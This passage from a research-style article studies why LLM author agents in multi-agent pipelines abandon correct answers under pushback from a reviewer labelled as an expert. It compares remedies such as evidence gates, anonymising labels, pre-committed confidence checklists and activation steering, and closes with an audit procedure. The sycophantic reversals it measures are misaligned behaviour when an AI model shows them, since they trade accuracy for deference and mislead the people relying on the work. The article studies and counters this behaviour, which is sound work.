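Harmful reversals fell by more than half, and the models fixed slightly more errors than before. That is a strong result for a one-paragraph remedy, but the models still lost more right answers than they gained, so they would have done better never to revise. The amount of filler in the prompts also changed with the gate.

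The gate had much less effect when the expert gave an argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the expert's answer in this test, which had no filler.

| Model | Expert wrong, no gate | Expert wrong, gate | Expert right, no gate | Expert right, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 24.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 20.2% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 27.3% |
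| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.9% | 10.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 9.4% | 8.5% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 22.2% | 29.6% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4's drop in harmful reversals is statistically significant (*p* = 0.013). It began with 223 of 249 answers right. Without the gate, it then got 55 of those wrong and corrected 15 others, ending at 73.5% accuracy. With the gate, it got 45 wrong and corrected 16, ending at 77.9%. The columns where the expert was right cover only 21 to 33 questions per model, so they show little except that the gate didn't obviously block corrections.

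The gate probably works on a bare answer because the model can easily see that the objection contains no evidence. An argument refers to the excerpt, so the model has to judge whether the excerpt supports it, which it was already getting wrong.

A gate can also increase reversals. In the tests with filler, Claude Opus 4.8 reversed on 3.6% of questions after an argued objection and 8.5% with the gate added. In the two open Llama models, the gate reduced useful corrections more than harmful reversals, by 15.6 points against 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. That still improves overall accuracy if 83% of first answers are right, as they were in the main audit, because the model gains about 5.7 points from fewer harmful reversals and loses 2.7 from fewer useful corrections.

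If the author agent writes code, its prompt can require it to run the code before accepting a reviewer's correction, which is a stricter check than rereading. In the running example, the prompt would tell the author to change the loop only if executing it gives a wrong total.

### Wording the reviewer's reliability

Tang and Lin also changed what the prompt said about the specialist. One version added "but they may be wrong", and another added that the assistant "has answered similar questions correctly in the past". The table gives the share of answers each model reversed.

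| Model | Anonymous | Expert | Expert with track record | Expert, may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.0% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.8% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 5.2% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The caveat reduced reversals in all five models, and the reduction was significant in four. The track record increased reversals in all five, and the increase was significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.5.

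These are reversal counts, so they don't show whether the models gave up good revisions or bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 1.4% is seven reversals in 500 questions. About 50 of its first answers were probably wrong, so it can't have fixed more than about one error in seven. The words "may be wrong" seem to have nearly stopped it from revising. Almost never revising is the best policy for an author that is usually right when the source always disagrees, but it would waste most of a competent reviewer's feedback.

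The caveat applies equally to every reviewer, so it doesn't help the author tell a good one from a bad one. A builder who has measured how often the reviewer's objections are right could put that figure in the prompt in place of the title. Batra and colleagues found that a poor record outweighed a professorship, which suggests that small models, at least, would use the figure. A track record carries the same danger as a title, since the models in this test relied on one that was of no use to them.

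### Removing names and titles

The simplest remedy is to delete the title from everything the author reads. Going by the main audit, that would help some author models and hurt others.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, went further and removed the labels that told an agent which answer was its own. (This Choi is not the first author of the ChatEval experiments.) Five copies of a model answered a question, then each read one other copy's answer and answered again. The ordinary prompt introduced the two texts as "your most recent opinion" and as the opinions of other agents. The anonymised prompt called them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2".

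For cases where the two answers differed, they measured conformity (the share in which the agent adopted the peer's answer) and obstinacy (the share in which it kept its own). In their model of the process, the gap between the two is

((belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)) / total belief.

The agents are copies, so neither is systematically more confident, and differences in their confidence should average out to zero over many disagreements. Any gap that remains comes from the labels. The table gives the results on medical exam questions.

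| Model | Conformity, labelled | Conformity, anonymised | Obstinacy, labelled | Obstinacy, anonymised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 51.2% | 19.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9% | 49.8% | 27.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 50.9% | 38.2% | 47.3% |
| Llama-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 40.8% | 48.6% | 47.5% |

Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed the agent towards its peer in 18 of 20 cases.

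For Qwen-32B on these questions, anonymising reduced how often agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, and reduced how often they made useful corrections by 14.9%. Between copies of the same model, a right agent faces a wrong peer exactly as often as a wrong agent faces a right one. Anonymising therefore improves accuracy unless, before anonymising, the correction rate was more than 64.3 / 14.9 = 4.3 times the rate of harmful reversal. That seems unlikely, given that the model adopted its peer's answer 80% of the time.

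Batra and colleagues found that their models gave more weight to a text labelled as their own earlier opinion, while Choi, Zhu and Li found that most models gave it less. Choi, Zhu and Li's prompt also told the agent to consider the other opinions and give "an updated response", which may have sounded like a request to change. The labels they removed were "self" and "peer", so their results show that anonymising can work but don't measure how much it helps against "Senior Reviewer".

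Anonymising reviewers removes useful information as well as misleading information. In *Who Endorsed It?*, a later version of their study, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) highlight DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, whose MedQA score rose by 38.1 points when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer. Hiding a title can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, unless the "expert" is only another copy of the model that wrote the work under review.

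A builder who wants to remove the title has to delete it from both the author's and the reviewer's prompts. If it stays in the reviewer's prompt, it can still make the reviewer more insistent or its reviews longer.

### Recording claims before the review arrives

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) changes the order in which the author agent does things and leaves the critic unchanged. The name comes from Annie Duke's book *Thinking in Bets*, which advises people to write down what they believe, and how firmly, before they learn how a decision turned out. Once they know the outcome, they misremember how strong the evidence looked. Bui treats a complaint from the critic like a bad outcome.

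Before the agent sees the reply to its work, it writes a private checklist of three to ten claims the work depends on. For each claim, it records a confidence between 0 and 1 and the evidence, such as a passing test, or "none (guess)". The checklist also lists approaches the agent has already ruled out. The agent then reads the reply alongside the checklist and identifies which claims the reply concerns. Its next step depends on the confidence it recorded for those claims.

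| | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence 0.5 or more | keep the work and ask which case failed | check the reported failure and revise only if it is real |
| Confidence below 0.5 | ask one question if several weak claims could be meant | fix that claim and leave the rest |

In the running example, the author would record that its loop includes n, with confidence 0.95, because a run with n = 3 gave 6. If the reviewer then wrote only "off-by-one error", the author would ask for an input that makes the code fail.

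Bui tested this on five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In the simplest test, the agent judged whether a finished patch met each requirement, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Ordinary agents' confidence that a requirement was met fell about as much when the patch met it as when it didn't. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met (744 of 6,074). With the checklist, they reversed 1 of 6,130.

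The timing matters. In another test, each model had 15 sound reports that received a mistaken complaint and five flawed reports that received a valid correction.

| Method | Sound reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed | Reports passing at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checklist | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Checklist written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Checklist without confidence figures | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 66% |
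| Checklist written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

The same checklist and rules recovered less than a quarter of the gain when the agent had already read the complaint. Bui attributes this to the agent writing a record that agrees with the critic. That explanation fits the finding that models in debates have often changed their answer before they write any reasoning.

However, a much simpler remedy did nearly as well on these reports. In a separate comparison, 64% passed with no remedy, 92% when the agent was only told to stand firm unless the reply gave new evidence, and 94% with the full checklist.

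The argument for the checklist is that a blanket rule also makes the agent ignore real bugs. In a small test with 3.5 Flash, agents received valid bug reports while they were still coding. Agents with the stand-firm rule changed nothing after 6 of 11 reports, and agents that only reviewed their own work ignored 7 of 10. Agents with the checklist responded to all 11 reports they received. Ordinary agents responded to all 14 of theirs and finished as many tasks as the checklist agents (6 of 17).

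Bui also ran longer coding sessions in which a simulated user sometimes complained about working code. The table gives the share of those complaints after which the agent edited its files, and the share of tasks that passed in the end.

| Model | Needless edits, ordinary | Needless edits, checklist | Tasks passed, ordinary | Tasks passed, checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 59.1% | 45% | 20% |
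| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0% | 25.0% | 20% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 45.5% | 45% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 50.0% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 57.9% | 22.9% | 30% | 35% |

Needless edits fell from 56–80% to 23–50% in four of the five models, but Flash-Lite didn't improve. Fewer needless edits did not reliably lead to more finished work. The pass rate fell in three models, and the rises in the other two are small enough to be chance (11 to 14 of 20 tasks for 3.8 Flash, 12 to 14 of 40 for 4.0 Argon). Needless edits are often harmless. With 3.8 Flash, only one of 20 mistaken complaints led an ordinary agent to break something that worked.

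Useful corrections fall by more than the headline results suggest. For example, on SycEval, a set of open-ended questions with pushback, Bui reports false reversals and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected. The share of wrong answers corrected can be calculated from these figures. It fell in all five models, by 6 to 18 points. For 3.5 Flash it fell from about 64% to 46%, while false reversals fell only from 9.4% to 5.4%. By the rule above, that trade is worthwhile only if more than 82% of the answers that people challenge are right.

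Something similar happened when a reviewer commented on finished patches and hidden tests determined who was right. Across the four Flash models, ordinary agents made no edit after 25 of 98 valid complaints, while agents with the checklist made none after 42 of 95. The checklist still raised the final pass rate in three of the four models.

A lighter version has the agent write the checklist only when it is less than 90% confident in its work. In sessions that mixed valid and mistaken complaints, this raised the share of real bugs that 3.8 Flash fixed from 52% to 74%. It also struck a better balance in those sessions than an evidence gate that told the agent to re-run the tests and change only what failed. But on 3.6 Flash the share of bugs fixed fell from 50% to zero, and all four Flash models finished fewer tasks.

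Bui's complaints mostly came from simulated users, and none came from a reviewer with an impressive title. The method should also work for an author agent, because it doesn't depend on who is complaining. It may work better there, since a model has more reason to obey a user than a fellow agent. But most of the mistaken complaints gave no reason, and Tang and Lin's gate also worked best on complaints of that kind. If a senior reviewer misquotes the Python documentation, its complaint is specific, so the author agent must check it, and the checklist protects the loop only if that check is sound.

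### Subtracting "expertise" from the model

Mammen and colleagues tried to remove the effect of titles inside the model. They took about 30 questions in each of three fields and wrote a correct answer to each in four styles, from the lowest rank of speaker to the highest. No title appeared in the text. In mathematics, for example, the professor-style and high-schooler-style answers reached the same result but differed in vocabulary, depth and confidence.

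They ran the highest and lowest styles through the model and stored its activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. For layer *l*, the steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v*ₗ = mean activation for professor-style answers − mean activation for high-schooler-style answers.

What the two sets share, such as the questions and the correctness of the answers, should mostly cancel, leaving a vector that represents sounding like an expert. To steer the model, the researchers subtracted this vector from its activations while it answered a question that included an endorsement.

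Subtracting the vector made the models less likely to follow a high-ranking endorser, which raised their accuracy when the endorsement was wrong. Mammen and colleagues report little effect on accuracy without endorsements, and the strongest effects in the middle layers. Adding the vector made a low-ranking endorser more persuasive. They built the vector from writing style alone, but it also changed how the models responded to titles. This suggests that these models represent an expert's title and an expert's prose in partly the same way.

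If so, subtracting it would also weaken expert-sounding arguments, including good ones. It would probably also remove much of the benefit of a correct endorsement, such as the 38.1 points above. A fair test needs to compare it with a random vector of the same size, because *Who is In Charge?* found that even random directions changed how models followed instructions. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a builder who uses a model only through an API can't apply it.

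### Testing one's own pipeline

Results differ so much between models that a builder has to measure the label effect, and any remedy for it, on the author model and prompts in use. Tang and Lin designed their audit with this in mind, and a builder can adapt it to a code author as follows.

1. Collect tasks with a known right outcome, such as hidden tests. Run the author once on each and store its work, marked right or wrong.
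2. Fix one review for each task. Include mistaken objections to right work and valid objections to wrong work, with the kind of reasons that the real reviewer gives.
3. Build two prompts from the stored work and the review, identical except for "Agent 2" and "Senior Reviewer". Compare the final text that the model receives, since templates can add differences. Tang and Lin checked their 953 September pairs this way.
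4. Send both at about the same time, along with a neutral prompt that only asks the author to reconsider. Leave the author's earlier turn in the conversation if the real pipeline does, because that changes the results a lot.
5. For each prompt, count right kept, right lost, wrong kept and wrong fixed separately.
6. To test a remedy, repeat steps 3 to 5 with the remedy added and the same stored work.

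Tang and Lin propose recording the results on an audit card. Their example card covers GPT-4o-mini in the test with identical arguments and no filler.

| Field | Recorded result |
| --- | --- |
| Model and date | GPT-4o-mini, July 2026 |
| Protocol | no filler, identical argument, questions with incomplete excerpts excluded |
| Paired questions and initial accuracy | 244, 91.8% |
| Right answers changed, wrong answers corrected | 27.7%, 70.0% |
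| Label effect on reversals | +4.9 points |
| Label effect on accuracy | −4.9 points (95% interval −8.6 to −1.6) |
| Accuracy after expert objection, against first answers | −19.7 points (−26.2 to −13.1) |

For an agent team it would be worth adding the exact wording of both titles and what the workflow does after a negative review.

The date is there because providers change their models, and a card for last spring's version may not describe this one.

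A test of this kind needs more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose the title changes what the author does on 5% of tasks. On 3.5% the author reverses only for "Senior Reviewer", and on 1.5% only for "Agent 2", so the label effect is 2 points. The other 95% of pairs come out the same and contribute nothing to the difference. If *d* is the share of pairs that differ and δ is the effect, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is

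*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² / δ².

With *d* = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the required number of tasks is (0.438 + 0.187)² / 0.0004, or about 980. A 1-point effect with the same *d* needs about 3,900 tasks, and a 5-point effect with 10% of pairs differing needs about 310.

With 250 tasks and a true 2-point effect, a typical result would be nine reversals only for the senior reviewer and four only for Agent 2. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The test would detect the effect less than 30% of the time. That is why the newer models' individual estimates were not significant, while all 953 pairs together gave an interval that excluded zero. (The four models answered the same questions, so Tang and Lin kept each question's answers together when they calculated it.)

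Useful corrections are even harder to measure. An author that is right 90% of the time gives only about 98 wrong first answers in 980 tasks, so a correction rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. A builder can add tasks that the author tends to fail, measure the rates for right and wrong answers separately, and put the author's real accuracy into the formula as *a*.
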